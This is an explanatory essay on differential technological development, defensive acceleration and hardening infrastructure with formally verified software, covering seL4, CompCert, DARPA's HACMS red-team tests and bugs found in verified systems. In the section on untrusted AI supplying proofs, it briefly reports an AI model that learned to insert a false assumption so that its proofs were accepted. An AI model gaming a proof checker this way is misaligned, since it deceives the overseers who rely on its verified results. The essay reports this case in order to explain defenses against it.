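# Differential technological development, defensive acceleration and the hardening of infrastructure with verified software

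## Attack, defense and proof: the basic ideas

Differential technological development, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2002, is the policy of speeding up technologies that reduce risk and slowing those that raise it. Defensive acceleration, or d/acc, has a similar aim. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed it in 2023 as a program of building technologies that favor defense without concentrating power. One way to favor defense is hardening, which means changing a system so that attacks on it fail. The most demanding way to harden software is formal verification, in which engineers prove mathematically that a program does what they require. The resemblance between these ideas doesn't show that the later ones came from the earlier ones, and the best evidence for that is citations.

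### Deny, watch or harden

A defender can deny an attacker his tools, watch for him, or harden the target. Against burglars, a town can restrict the sale of lockpicks or put patrols on the street, and a householder can fit a lock that can't be picked. A hospital has the same options against computer intruders, who need a program that exploits a flaw in its software. Makers of flaw-finding tools can refuse to supply an intruder, hospital staff can monitor the network and cut him off, or the software's makers can fix the flaw so that his program no longer works.

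Denial works only if somebody controls the tool, and it weakens with every copy that leaks. Watching works only if it catches the attacker before he finishes, which usually means observing many people who intend no harm. Hardening doesn't require knowing who the attacker is, but the defender must know exactly what the target should and should not do, and must reach every copy of it. Bostrom later emphasized watching in his vulnerable world hypothesis, the claim that continued invention will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless policing and global governance become far stronger. Other writers hold that only a pivotal act, a single decisive use of AI that removes the danger from all later AI systems, would be enough.

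In practice, the methods overlap. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) imagined DNA synthesis machines that would run only with a proof of safety, and chip factories that would sell processors only after similar checks. Such machines would deny a terrorist his tool only if he could not tamper with the check, so denial here depends on a hardened machine.

### The offense-defense balance

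How much hardening can help a defender depends on costs. The offense-defense balance is the amount a defender must spend to offset a given amount of spending by an attacker. The term comes from military studies, where Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, defined it as the ratio of the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory to the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If a garrison costs $10 million and an army able to dislodge it costs $30 million, the ratio is three and defense is cheaper.

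Writers on computer security use the phrase "offense-defense balance" more loosely. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists senses that concern cost, damage and difficulty, and concludes that asking which side the balance favors is probably less useful than pushing it toward defense. That seems like good advice, but following it requires knowing which way a given technology will move the balance, and often the same technology can move it either way. The standard example, used in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), is a tool that finds flaws in software, which defenders can then repair or attackers can exploit.

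The outcome depends partly on how hard both sides search. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, modeled ground invasions and attacks through undiscovered software flaws. In both cases, they found that growing investment favors offense when investment is low and defense once it is high enough. A toy calculation shows why. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, each side independently finds the same number of them, and the defender repairs the ones it finds. If each side finds 10, the attacker can expect to have about 9 that the defender missed. That number rises to 25 if each finds 50, then falls to 9 if each finds 90 and to zero if each finds all 100. So giving both sides a better search tool helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

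The shift in the defender's favor comes late, however. When each side finds 99 of the 100 flaws, the attacker has almost certainly found the one that the defender missed, and one may be enough. The calculation also assumes that the defender spends as much as the attacker. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) objects that many companies may not, and an attacker who invests will have the advantage over a defender who does not, at any level of technology.

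More defensive spending may even undermine itself. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) measures the balance at the margin. Write q for a system's insecurity, a for the attacker's investment in AI and d for the defender's. The ratio is then

R = (∂q/∂a) / (−∂q/∂d),

that is, the insecurity that one more unit of attack adds, over the insecurity that one more unit of defense removes. Below 1, the defender gets more for his money. But in this model attackers also profit from degrading the defenses already in place, and that profit grows with d, so a defender who starts with an advantage can lose it as he spends. This looks like the opposite of what Garfinkel and Dafoe found, and the difference seems to lie in what the money buys. An AI system that monitors a network is itself something to attack. A flaw that the defender has removed leaves nothing behind to degrade.

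*Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, argues for eliminating software flaws altogether instead of searching for them one at a time. Attackers now have the advantage because defenders must secure every entry point, but ARIA attributes this to how people build software. If engineers can state everything a program may do and prove that it never does anything else, attackers have no flaws left to find. ARIA limits this claim to what it calls pure cyber, meaning attacks that consist of sending bits through wires. Attackers could still trick employees, exploit misconfigured systems, tamper with suppliers or physically eavesdrop on hardware.

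### Proving a program correct

A program might keep a block of 1,000 bytes in memory and let users read parts of it. A user requests a part by giving two whole numbers, a starting position s and a length n, and a small routine checks the request and returns yes or no. If it returns yes to a request that runs past the end of the block, the user reads whatever lies next in memory, which might be somebody's password.

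Each number has 32 bits, so there are 2^64 possible requests, about 1.8 × 10^19. A computer that tested a billion of them every second would need about 585 years to finish. Testers therefore try a sample, and they can miss a flaw that only a few requests trigger.

Formal verification starts from a specification, a precise statement of what the program must and must not do. Here the specification could be that, for every s and n, the program returns yes exactly when s + n ≤ 1000, where "+" is ordinary addition of whole numbers. We then write the program, which returns yes if n ≤ 1000 and s ≤ 1000 − n, and no otherwise.

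The proof has two halves. First, suppose the routine returns yes. Then n is at most 1,000, so 1000 − n is not negative and the machine computes it correctly. Since s ≤ 1000 − n, adding n to both sides gives s + n ≤ 1000. Now suppose that s + n ≤ 1000. Neither number is negative, so n ≤ 1000, and subtracting n from both sides gives s ≤ 1000 − n, so the routine returns yes. This reasoning doesn't depend on which s and n the user picked, so a few lines cover all 2^64 requests.

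For a real program, the proof may run to many thousands of lines, and no reader could reliably catch every mistake. Engineers therefore write the specification, program and proof in a formal language and give them to a proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule of logic. In Lean and Isabelle/HOL, two widely used systems, a small core called the kernel does the checking. Researchers have used such tools to verify an entire operating-system kernel, seL4, and the American military's HACMS program hired attackers to test the security of vehicles that ran verified software.

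### A valid proof and an unsafe program

A proof shows only that a program meets its specification. Suppose the engineer had written the specification with the machine's own addition, which on 32-bit numbers starts again at 0 after 4,294,967,295. A simpler routine, "answer yes if s + n ≤ 1000", would then meet the specification, and the proof would be trivial because the program and the specification are the same formula. But if a user asks for 10 bytes from position 4,294,967,290, the machine computes the sum as 4 instead of 4,294,967,300, and the routine answers yes. The program then lets the user read memory he should never see, even though the proof is correct.

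Testing would have done better here. About one request in 4.3 million goes wrong, so random tests that compared the routine with ordinary arithmetic would probably expose the flaw within a second, though tests against the faulty specification would never expose it. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, writes in *Proof Assistants in the Age of AI*, "You need to trust not just the proof, but the specification." He holds that a person has to read the formal statement and confirm that it captures what people meant.

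A specification can also be true but too weak. A group of ten AI agents wrote and verified lean-zip, a version of the common compression library zlib. One of its main theorems is that, for any data smaller than a gigabyte, compressing and then decompressing gives back the original. This guarantee is useful, but two routines that leave the data unchanged would also satisfy it, and on its own it implies nothing about a file that an attacker has made by hand.

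*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on the blog To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, describes its author's attack on lean-zip. He removed the theorems so that his AI agent would not know the code was verified, then had the agent run the program on altered and malformed inputs. In about 105 million runs, the agent found no memory flaw in the verified code, but it found two flaws elsewhere. The first was in the part that reads archive files, about which nothing had been proved. A 156-byte file that listed its contents as several exabytes made the program request more memory than the machine had, and crash. The second was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code on which every compiled Lean program depends. The runtime added 24 to a requested size without checking whether the sum would wrap around, so an enormous request produced a buffer of about 23 bytes. This is the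 odometer error again, in code that the proofs assumed to be correct. Both flaws were in code the proofs did not cover, though one weekend's attack on one library cannot settle how safe verified software is in general.

Engineers call everything that a proof takes for granted its trusted computing base. *Trust*, a guide to checking Lean proofs, includes in this base the soundness of the logic, the checker, and the hardware and operating system on which the checker runs. Anyone who runs the verified program must also trust the compilers that turn it into machine instructions. An attacker can target any of these layers. A compiler, for example, may introduce a flaw that the original program did not have. Verifying the compiled program, and eventually the chip, can reduce what must be trusted but cannot eliminate it.

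### Why an untrusted AI can supply the proof

It doesn't matter whether a proof comes from a professor, a machine or someone trying to deceive, because the checker examines the proof itself. This is practical because proofs are hard to find but easy to check. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, as Tegmark and Omohundro point out, while a checker for the Metamath system needs only 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof.

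A miniature case from Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, makes the difference visible. Somebody claims that no setting of two switches, x and y, meets four demands at once:

1. x is on or y is on.
2. x is on or y is off.
3. x is off or y is on.
4. x is off or y is off.

The proof takes two steps. If x were off, demand 1 would force y on and demand 2 would fail, so x must be on. But then demand 3 forces y on, and demand 4 fails. A reader can check this without knowing how its author found it. With a thousand switches, nobody could try all 2^1000 settings, but if a proof of manageable length exists, a checker could still verify it by looking up the demands named at each step.

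Programmers have used this asymmetry to run code from strangers. In proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in the 1990s, a program arrives with a proof that it follows the receiver's safety rules, and the receiver checks the proof before running the program. A recent example is *Keel* (2026), a verified proof checker for small programs that users load into the core of the Linux operating system. Its developers used AI tools to help write the checker and its proofs, but they rely on Lean, not the AI, to check those proofs. Tegmark and Omohundro set a stricter rule, under which an AI may write the code and the proof but not the proof checker. Keel would break that rule, although Lean has checked the proof that Keel is sound.

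An AI rewarded for getting proofs accepted may learn to take shortcuts, though. Philipp recounts a case in which a model learned to insert a false assumption from which any statement can be proved. A careful user therefore has the tools list every assumption behind a theorem and keeps the specification where the AI cannot change it. The Lean reference manual groups unreviewed AI-written proofs with malicious ones and recommends its strictest checks for high-risk uses.

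The checker can have flaws too. In July 2026 Lean's developers fixed a bug that let a malicious program make the kernel accept any statement as a theorem, even a false one (Lean, 2026). A second, independently written checker did not share the bug, which is the argument for running more than one. But that checker had a different bug, and a researcher showed that a single crafted proof could exploit both bugs.

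## Differential technological development: choosing which inventions come first, 1986–2024

### Drexler's active shields

People tried to prepare defenses against war long before anyone had a theory of differential technological development. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* cites the Mohists, a Chinese school of the Warring States era, who tried to talk rulers out of attacking other states and spread knowledge of defensive warfare to make conquest impractical. The modern discussion starts with nanotechnology. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler (1986) imagined assemblers, molecular machines that could build almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. He warned that a single speck of the wrong kind could multiply until it had destroyed all life.

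Drexler expected dangerous replicators to arrive before defenses against them, because the replicators would be far simpler to design, just as a bacterium is far simpler than an immune system. Engineers would also need assemblers to build the defenses, so some period of danger looked unavoidable.

Drexler suggested several ways to gain time. The builders of the first assemblers could release only limited ones, programmed to make certain things and nothing else. Experimenters could use sealed laboratories the size of a thumb, each with a small charge that would burn the contents if anyone tried to break in. The builders could also destroy the records of how they had made the first assemblers. He thought these measures would only delay independent inventors. Stopping them for good would take universal policing on a totalitarian scale, which he judged about as dangerous as the problem it was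 meant to solve.

Drexler's long-term answer was the active shield, an automated defense that would hunt down dangerous replicators much as white blood cells do germs. Engineers would pit attackers and shields against each other inside the sealed laboratories, then test the best shields in space. Drexler argued that this could work because living things have held off microbes through a billion years of competition, and because defenders fight on prepared ground with stockpiled resources. The analogy with living things is weaker than it looks, because a species can survive a plague that kills half its members, while one serious failure of a shield could let replicators consume the biosphere.

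The plan also needed a "leading force", preferably a group of democracies, with an overwhelming military advantage. Drexler expected it to use that advantage to keep opponents from catching up, so the shields would face only attackers working in secret. Buterin's d/acc rejects such concentrated power. The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organization, has since revived Drexler's term in *Defend Against Physical Threats*, a chapter on "multipolar" active shields.

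Drexler considered stopping the research and rejected every version of the idea. If one country banned it, a more repressive one might take the lead. A worldwide ban would be almost impossible to verify, because replicators are microscopic and software is intangible, whereas nuclear weapons need rare isotopes and large plants. But he wanted activists to press for "selective, intelligently targeted delay" of threats until defenses were ready. Combined with the work on shields, this is differential technological development, although he didn't use the term.

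### Bostrom's proposal

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) introduced the term "differential technological development" in a survey of dangers that could wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Some of Drexler's influence on the paper is documented. Bostrom cites *Engines of Creation* on the active shield and the difficulty of regulating nanotechnology, and he presented an earlier version of the paper at a Foresight Institute gathering in 2001. He cites nobody for differential development itself, so although Drexler's "targeted delay" probably influenced the idea, this is not proven.

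Bostrom compared his proposal with bans and with force. He thought it probably impossible to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential. An imperfectly enforced ban may be enough when each violation does limited harm, as when a few factories go on making ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single release of self-replicating nanobots could be terminal. Treaties would help, though some governments might refuse to sign. Bostrom argued that other states should be ready to use force preemptively in the extreme case where a state pressed ahead with assemblers and refused regulation.

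Differential technological development is a less drastic option. People can at least influence how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order, so Bostrom wanted them to favor those that make other technologies less hazardous. In nanotechnology, this would mean deploying defenses before many independent powers could attack. In biotechnology, it would mean promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics while delaying biological weapons as long as possible.

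A recent accident suggested that biological defenses might not keep up on their own. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice had produced a form of mousepox that killed every unprotected mouse and half of the vaccinated ones.

Bostrom regarded developments that help offense and defense equally as neutral for security, unless "responsible" countries made them first. He also recommended two technologies that many readers would now consider dangerous. One was superintelligence, whose risks he thought humanity would have to face eventually. If it came early, it could speed up work on nanotechnology and so shorten the time between the first dangerous replicators and adequate defenses. The other was surveillance, which would make regulations easier to enforce. He hoped that citizens would also be able to monitor the surveillance agencies.

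### If everything gets built, order still matters

Bostrom returned to the principle in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he addressed the fatalist objection that trying to steer a feasible technology's development is pointless if it will be built sooner or later. He accepts something close to the objection's premise. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Technological completion conjecture*, he conjectures that people will eventually obtain every capability that the laws of physics allow, provided that scientific and technological efforts do not cease.

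The fatalist's conclusion doesn't follow, because the order of inventions can matter even if the same ones are eventually made. If a vaccine that works against an engineered plague is invented five years before the plague rather than five years after, the number of dead may differ by millions. Bostrom therefore held that it matters when a technology arrives, who develops it and in what context, and that governments can influence all of these by "turning funding spigots on or off". In *Superintelligence*, and again in the same words in a 2019 paper, he gave special weight to technologies that raise or reduce existential risk.

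The policy doesn't depend on the conjecture being true. If some dangerous inventions can be prevented forever, steering becomes easier. The policy fails only if nobody can change when technologies arrive, and there is some evidence that people can. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, suggests that opponents of nuclear power stopped or greatly delayed certain kinds of reactor by making them too expensive to develop, without a direct ban. He thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly, since a lock that won't stop a determined burglar is still worth having. His criticism is fair where partial success counts, but it doesn't answer Bostrom's case in which a single breach is fatal.

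### Safety, defensive and substitute technologies

Bostrom's principle gave funders little help in deciding what to fund. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, who explicitly adapted the idea from Bostrom, divided risk-reducing technologies into three kinds:

- A safety technology modifies the risky technology itself so that it does less harm.
- A defensive technology reduces the harm without modifying the risky technology.
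- A substitute technology provides similar benefits at less risk.

A coal-fired power station can illustrate all three types. Equipment that captures carbon dioxide at the chimney is a safety technology, a sea wall that protects a town from the rising ocean is a defensive one, and a solar farm that replaces the station is a substitute. The label depends on which risk we consider. For example, a verified operating system is a substitute for one full of flaws and also a defense against the tools intruders use to find flaws.

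Climate policy was their main precedent because governments had already reduced a risk by advancing low-emission technologies ahead of others. Policymakers can repeat this elsewhere only if they can anticipate or identify a technology's effects and change when it arrives relative to other technologies. The researchers found both "sometimes viable".

*Differential technology development*, by Sandbrink and colleagues, became more modest in revision. Its original abstract proposed a principle of responsible innovation and claimed that it could be useful even late in the spread of a harmful technology. A revision from December 2023 describes one lens for generating options, which policymakers should then weigh more broadly. This change seems right, since a technology that reduces one risk may raise another, and a classification built around a specific risk will not reveal that. In January 2025,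 a biosecurity course assigned the paper and asked students to apply it to the biological risks from advances in AI and biotechnology.

### Why markets underfund defense

If defensive technologies are valuable, we might expect companies to build them without outside encouragement, and sometimes they do. Nielsen describes a "safety loop", in which customers see a danger, demand protection and reward whoever supplies it. For example, three de Havilland Comets, the first model of commercial jet airliner, crashed within a year. The Comet never really recovered, while rival manufacturers quickly learned to build much safer aircraft.

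The loop fails when the people who buy a product don't bear its risks. Nielsen lists harms that fall on third parties, take decades to appear, spread thinly over many people or are hard to measure. Refrigerators show the loop both working and failing. Early models used ammonia, and the switch to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) reduced the danger to owners. But CFCs also damage the ozone layer, which no household could protect for itself by buying a different refrigerator.

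A software company faces the same incentives. Suppose it could spend $1 million to remove flaws that would otherwise cause $5 million of damage, $500,000 of it to its customers and the rest to everyone else. Society would gain five times what the work cost. But if customers will pay only to avoid their own losses, the company loses $500,000 by doing it.

Nielsen suggests ways to close this gap between private and public benefit. A government could tax a product according to the harm it does to others, and investors could set up a venture fund for risk-reducing technologies. He also mentions dominant assurance contracts, in which an organizer collects pledges for a public good and pays the pledgers a bonus if too few people join. These remedies address different failures. A tax is hardest to apply to the dangers that worry Bostrom most, because nobody can measure the harm from a catastrophe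 that has not happened.

Institutions may already have moved somewhat toward safety. Economic growth slowed around 1970, about when governments began to regulate new products more strictly. Nielsen suggests, as a plausible contributor to the slowdown, that societies may have been trading some innovation for better management of risk. Economists have other explanations, such as that inventors had already made the most important discoveries.

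### How much difference the order makes

A small model shows what changing the order can achieve. Suppose that a dangerous technology will arrive in 10 years and a complete defense in 20, and that every year in between carries a 2% chance of catastrophe. The chance of surviving one such year is 0.98, so the cumulative risk over a gap of g years is

P = 1 − 0.98^g.

If the defense arrives ten years after the danger, the risk is 18.3%. If funders bring the defense forward by six years, or regulators delay the danger by six, the gap shrinks to four years and the risk falls to 7.8%.

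Suppose instead that all technology advances twice as fast. The danger arrives in year 5 and the defense in year 10, leaving a five-year gap and a risk of 9.6%. Uniform acceleration therefore also reduces the risk, and tripling the speed would lower it to 6.5%, less than under the targeted policy. But uniform acceleration can't make the defense arrive before the danger, which would reduce the risk in this model to zero.

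The benefit of uniform acceleration depends on assumptions that may well be false, including that the yearly risk stays at 2%. Faster progress may raise that risk by making the weapon cheaper and available to more people. If all technology advances twice as fast, the benefit disappears once the yearly risk reaches 1 − 0.98², or 3.96%. At 5% a year, the five-year gap carries a risk of 22.6%, more than the original ten-year gap.

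Another assumption in the model is that faster research speeds up every part of developing the defense. Suppose 12 of the defense's 20 years go to trials, manufacturing and installation, which faster research does not shorten. Doubling the speed of research then brings the danger in year 5 and the defense in year 16. The gap grows to 11 years and the risk to 19.9%. In general, doubling the speed lengthens the gap if the part that research can't speed up takes longer than the original gap. This matters for hardening because engineers may learn to write verified software much faster than hospitals can replace their machines.

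Finally, the model includes only one danger. If inventors keep producing new dangers, doubling their speed creates twice as many gaps, each half as long, so the number of dangerous years per century stays the same.

Bostrom's argument for early superintelligence is a version of this calculation, and Nielsen similarly objects that superintelligence would make the situation worse if it helped attackers more than defenders. The funder Open Philanthropy tried to put numbers on the question in *Differential Technological Development: Some Early Thinking*, using a survey of participants at a 2008 conference on catastrophic risk. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 19%, including 5 percentage points from advanced AI.

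The analysis spread the other 14 percentage points of risk evenly over the 85 years from 2015 and assumed that safe AI would make those risks negligible. Getting AI a year earlier therefore removes about 0.16 points of other risk. Hurrying would cancel this benefit if it raised the risk from AI by 3.3%, from 5% to about 5.16%. If 20 more years of safety research would halve the risk from AI, losing one of those years adds an average of 0.125 points, so acceleration would slightly reduce total risk.

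A modestly higher estimate of the risk from AI would reverse that result. Under the same assumptions, acceleration becomes harmful once the risk from AI exceeds about 47% of all other risks combined, and the survey's estimate was already 36%. The analysis also ignores which country or company gets AI first, and its author had little confidence in the survey's estimates. He called the net effect unclear, and a model like this probably can't support a stronger conclusion.

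### Can anyone foresee the effects?

Choosing an order requires predicting what each technology will do, and the field's founders have a mixed record. Drexler and Bostrom both worried most about molecular assemblers. In a later report on atomically precise manufacturing, the modern name for much the same technology, Open Philanthropy found no consensus that it was feasible and was highly uncertain whether speeding it up would do more good than harm. Nielsen suspects that few people would now classify work on superintelligence as risk-reducing, as Bostrom did in 2002. He wonders whether such judgments simply follow the public worries of the time. He also expects surveillance to increase risk by default.

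Sandbrink and colleagues can reply that policymakers don't always have to predict. Governments began to favor low-emission technologies after scientists had identified the harm from fossil fuels, and that was still useful. But this reply works only for harms that accumulate slowly enough for people to notice and respond. It doesn't work for a replicator that could destroy the biosphere on its first release, the kind of danger that led Bostrom to the policy.

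Nielsen recommends that independent evaluators with different views regularly reassess each technology, and that historians study which past inventions had surprising effects. A cautious funder could also favor defenses that are useful even if the feared technology never arrives. Bostrom makes this argument for disease monitoring, stockpiled antidotes and quarantine drills, which would probably be worth their cost against ordinary epidemics. Repairing software flaws has the same advantage, since criminals already exploit them.

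### Technologies that serve both sides

Even with perfect foresight, people could not divide technologies neatly into defensive and offensive ones. Nielsen cites Ronald Reagan's plan for a missile shield. It looks purely defensive, but many analysts feared that a country safe from retaliation would be more willing to strike first, and that its rival might attack before the shield was finished. He also points out that a vaccine can become part of a weapon if an army vaccinates its own people and then releases the disease.

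Drexler had tried to solve this problem for missiles in 1986. He proposed a system in space that would fire automatically, and only at massive flights of missiles, so that nobody could use it to attack a city or blockade space. If it were built so that it could not tell one side's missiles from the other's, it would protect both. Other countries could inspect the design and key components to confirm this. *Engines of Creation* presents the idea as an option that might prove impractical. Much depends on the inspections, because a builder who could secretly exempt his own missiles would have the advantage that Reagan's critics feared.

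A more recent post, *Beyond Defensive Technology*, discusses a similar question in general terms, whether engineers could make technologies that work only when they are actually being used for defense. It explicitly draws on Bostrom, Sandbrink and colleagues, Nielsen and Buterin, but doesn't mention Drexler's missile system among these earlier theories.

Hardening comes closer to this ideal than most defenses, because nobody can use a correct memory check to attack. But a government that has secured its own networks has less to fear from retaliation and may feel freer to attack others, as with the missile shield. This risk is smallest when everybody can get the same protection, which is a reason to give hardened software away.

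### Competitors who will not hold back

Rivals may also refuse to cooperate. If one laboratory delays a dangerous technology, another can build it, and the cautious laboratory has merely given up its influence. Drexler made this argument against local bans, and Bostrom noted that strategic bargaining could prevent a treaty even if every country would benefit from one.

The objection applies mainly to delay. A country that develops a vaccine or repairs its software doesn't need its rivals' permission, and it benefits even if they do nothing. In the model above, suppose that funders hope to cut the ten-year gap to four by bringing the defense forward three years and delaying the danger by three. If competitors ignore the delay completely, the gap still shrinks to seven years and the risk falls from 18.3% to 13.2%, which is less than half of the reduction the funders hoped for.

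Delay can also sometimes work without universal consent. Nielsen points to ASML, a Dutch company with a near-monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing computer chips. The United States pressed ASML to restrict sales to China, and Nielsen thinks a rival might need well over a decade to match its machines. Such bottlenecks are rare, and he found that people in the industry disagreed about why this one exists. Drexler and Bostrom both worried about technologies with no such bottleneck, which a small group could build from common materials once it knew how.

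## Proved software put under attack, 2009–2017

Developers can harden software without a rival's consent, but for decades researchers could not formally verify programs complex enough to be useful. Two projects changed this, one by verifying an operating-system kernel and the other by verifying a compiler, and neither grew out of a debate about AI.

### The seL4 kernel

The kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with unlimited access to the hardware, so a flaw in it can undermine every other program on the machine. A microkernel keeps only the essentials, such as dividing up memory and passing messages between programs. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) presented seL4, a microkernel of 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. They believed it was the first complete, general-purpose kernel with a proof that its code does what its specification requires.

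A group at UCLA had tried something similar in the late 1970s. After five person-years, it had finished 90% of its specification and 20% of its proofs, and the simplifications that made the proofs feasible had made the kernel ten times slower. seL4 could pass messages almost as fast as the best unverified kernels, although its team verified the optimized message-passing code only later.

The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. An abstract specification defines what each request to the kernel must achieve. A more detailed model, which the team translated automatically from a working prototype, adds the data structures and algorithms. The third is the C code. The team proved that the model does only what the specification allows, and that the C code does only what the model allows. The kernel therefore never crashes or gets stuck in an infinite loop, and no program can subvert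 it with a malformed request. The proof assumes that the compiler, assembly code, start-up code, cache handling and hardware work correctly.

Most of the work went into invariants, which are statements that must be true before and after every operation. One invariant might be that every entry in a list of waiting programs points to a real program. The team had to show that operations on the list preserve this and that nothing else in the kernel breaks it. This is one reason the effort of verification can grow faster than the size of the system. A kernel with 50 operations and 150 invariants has 7,500 combinations to check. Doubling both numbers gives 30,000, though tools can handle many of them automatically.

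For the same reason, small changes can take a lot of work to verify. The team once added a single-use permission for replying to messages, which changed less than 5% of the code. Verifying the kernel again took about a person-year because the new feature broke invariants in many places. Local optimizations, by contrast, took little work to verify again.

Students who used the kernel and engineers who adapted it to another processor had found 16 defects before verification of the C code began in earnest. Verification uncovered another 144. Most were typing errors, misreadings of the specification or incomplete updates, but many of these could have crashed the kernel or opened it to attack.

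The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, including 9 for general tools and libraries. The kernel itself took 2.2 person-years. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, puts the whole project at about 25 person-years. That is about 370 lines of code per person-year, or 300 counting only the 7,500 lines that the proof covered. Klein and colleagues expected a second verified kernel to need only eight person-years, about twice their estimate for an ordinary kernel of that size.

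### The CompCert compiler

The 2009 seL4 proof went only as far as the C code and assumed that the compiler was correct. In *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, Leroy addressed this weakness with CompCert, a compiler for a large subset of C. He proved that the assembly code it produces behaves as the source code does, so if engineers prove that a source program is safe, the compiled program is also safe. The seL4 team later took a different approach. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues proved directly that the kernel's compiled code matches its C code.

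CompCert took less work than seL4, though estimates of how much differ. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) gives 42,000 lines of program and proof and three person-years. *Verifying a compiler* (Leroy, 2011) gives 50,000 lines and four person-years. A later estimate is about 100,000 lines of proof and six person-years, presumably because the compiler kept growing.

Fisher and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference from seL4. A compiler's correctness can be specified in one sentence (the compiled program must behave like the original), whereas the abstract specification of seL4 runs to 4,900 lines. A compiler also works in separate passes that can each be proved correct separately, while the parts of a microkernel depend heavily on one another.

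CompCert also did well in an independent test. In 2011 the programming-language researcher John Regehr reported that his tool, which tests compilers with randomly generated programs, had found 325 bugs in C compilers. The few in CompCert were in an unverified part of the compiler and in its model of the hardware. The tool had found no errors in the verified part after six years of processor time.

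### Hackers against a helicopter

None of this showed that verified software would stop a determined attacker. Cars were an obvious concern because software now controls their brakes, steering and locks. In 2011 researchers showed that they could replace all the software in a car without touching it. One method used a song that played normally on a PC but took over the car's CD player.

DARPA, the American military's research agency, ran the HACMS program to find out whether formal methods could protect vehicles from such attacks. Fisher and colleagues report that the existence of seL4 and CompCert was crucial to DARPA's decision to fund it. Their paper cites no work on differential technological development.

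The best-described vehicles are a small open-source quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter big enough to carry two pilots. DARPA gave a red team (testers hired to attack the vehicles) six weeks with the documentation and source code. The testers found serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle. They could connect to the quadcopter in flight, stop it from responding to its operator, crash the operator's computer and fly the quadcopter themselves.

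The researchers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software. They rewrote the flight controls and much of the radio communication in a new programming language designed to rule out memory errors, and ran them on a new operating system. They proved that the whole system was free of such errors and would discard any message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials. They also proved that it would eventually act on every valid message it received, though an attacker could still jam the radio. The red team got another six weeks and all the source code, but failed to break in.

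The rebuilt quadcopter had about 80,000 lines of what the researchers called high-assurance code. At seL4's rate of 370 lines per person-year, full proofs for all of it would have taken more than 200 person-years. The researchers were able to finish within their 16 months because they proved much less about most of the code, mainly that it was free of memory errors, not that it always behaved correctly.

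The researchers made the next test harder by adding an unverified part, a camera application running on Linux, because few manufacturers can replace all of a vehicle's software. They used seL4 to keep it apart from the verified code on the same computer. This time the testers started inside the vehicle, with full administrator rights over Linux. They destroyed the camera application while the quadcopter was flying, but they couldn't get out of their compartment or disturb the flight. The helicopter also withstood the attack, and its safety pilot noticed no difference in how it handled.

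In the last phase, the researchers added a verified monitor to keep the helicopter inside a set area even if other software failed. It worked against a maintenance worker who loaded malicious software and against a camera that arrived infected. The program left the hardware unverified, and the red team could not attack it physically.

These results are impressive, but they don't show how much of the improvement came from proof. The original quadcopter had essentially no security, so ordinary authentication would also have stopped some of the first attacks. The test with Linux is better evidence, because the flight depended on isolation that the seL4 team had proved. Even so, the researchers didn't give the testers a similar vehicle with a good unverified kernel for comparison. DARPA staff also helped write the published account.

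The AI safety researcher David Dalrymple, known as Davidad, drew a much stronger conclusion in *flexHEG*. He said HACMS had shown that software can be "completely free of exploitable bugs", and that in software "the defender just wins". He excluded physical attacks and tampering with suppliers. But a red team's failure to find exploitable bugs in six weeks doesn't prove that there are none, and the proofs covered only certain properties of certain components.

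### Sixteen bugs in verified systems

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) searched IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar for flaws that proofs miss. These three research prototypes keep copies of the same data on several computers. They follow protocols, rules that keep the copies consistent even when computers crash or messages go missing. Such protocols are notoriously hard to implement correctly.

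Over more than eight months, the researchers found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols. Eleven were in the layer that connects the verified code to the network, the disk and the rest of the operating system. Three were in the verification tools, and two were in specifications.

Most of the 11 bugs in the connecting layer came from false assumptions about the outside world. Chapar's verified code assumed a reliable network, but its servers communicated by a method that can lose or duplicate messages. When a message arrived twice, a server could overwrite new data with old. Verdi deleted its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data. Nine of the 11 bugs could make a server crash or hang.

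The bugs in the tools were fewer but more alarming. IronFleet's build tool reported success if the program that searched for proofs crashed, even when the code being checked contained a false assertion. IronFleet also came with mismatched libraries that caused this crash. A developer could therefore have "verified" a faulty program without seeing any warning.

The researchers exposed one gap in IronFleet's specification by changing seven lines of the program so that it no longer recognized repeated requests. The altered program still passed verification, although a request such as a bank transfer might now go through twice. IronFleet's developers replied that they already knew the specification didn't cover repeated requests and did not consider this a bug.

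For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues read a year of bug reports for four unverified systems and found 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. This suggests that verification worked where the developers applied it. The researchers warn against comparing total bug counts, because the unverified systems were much larger and had far more users.

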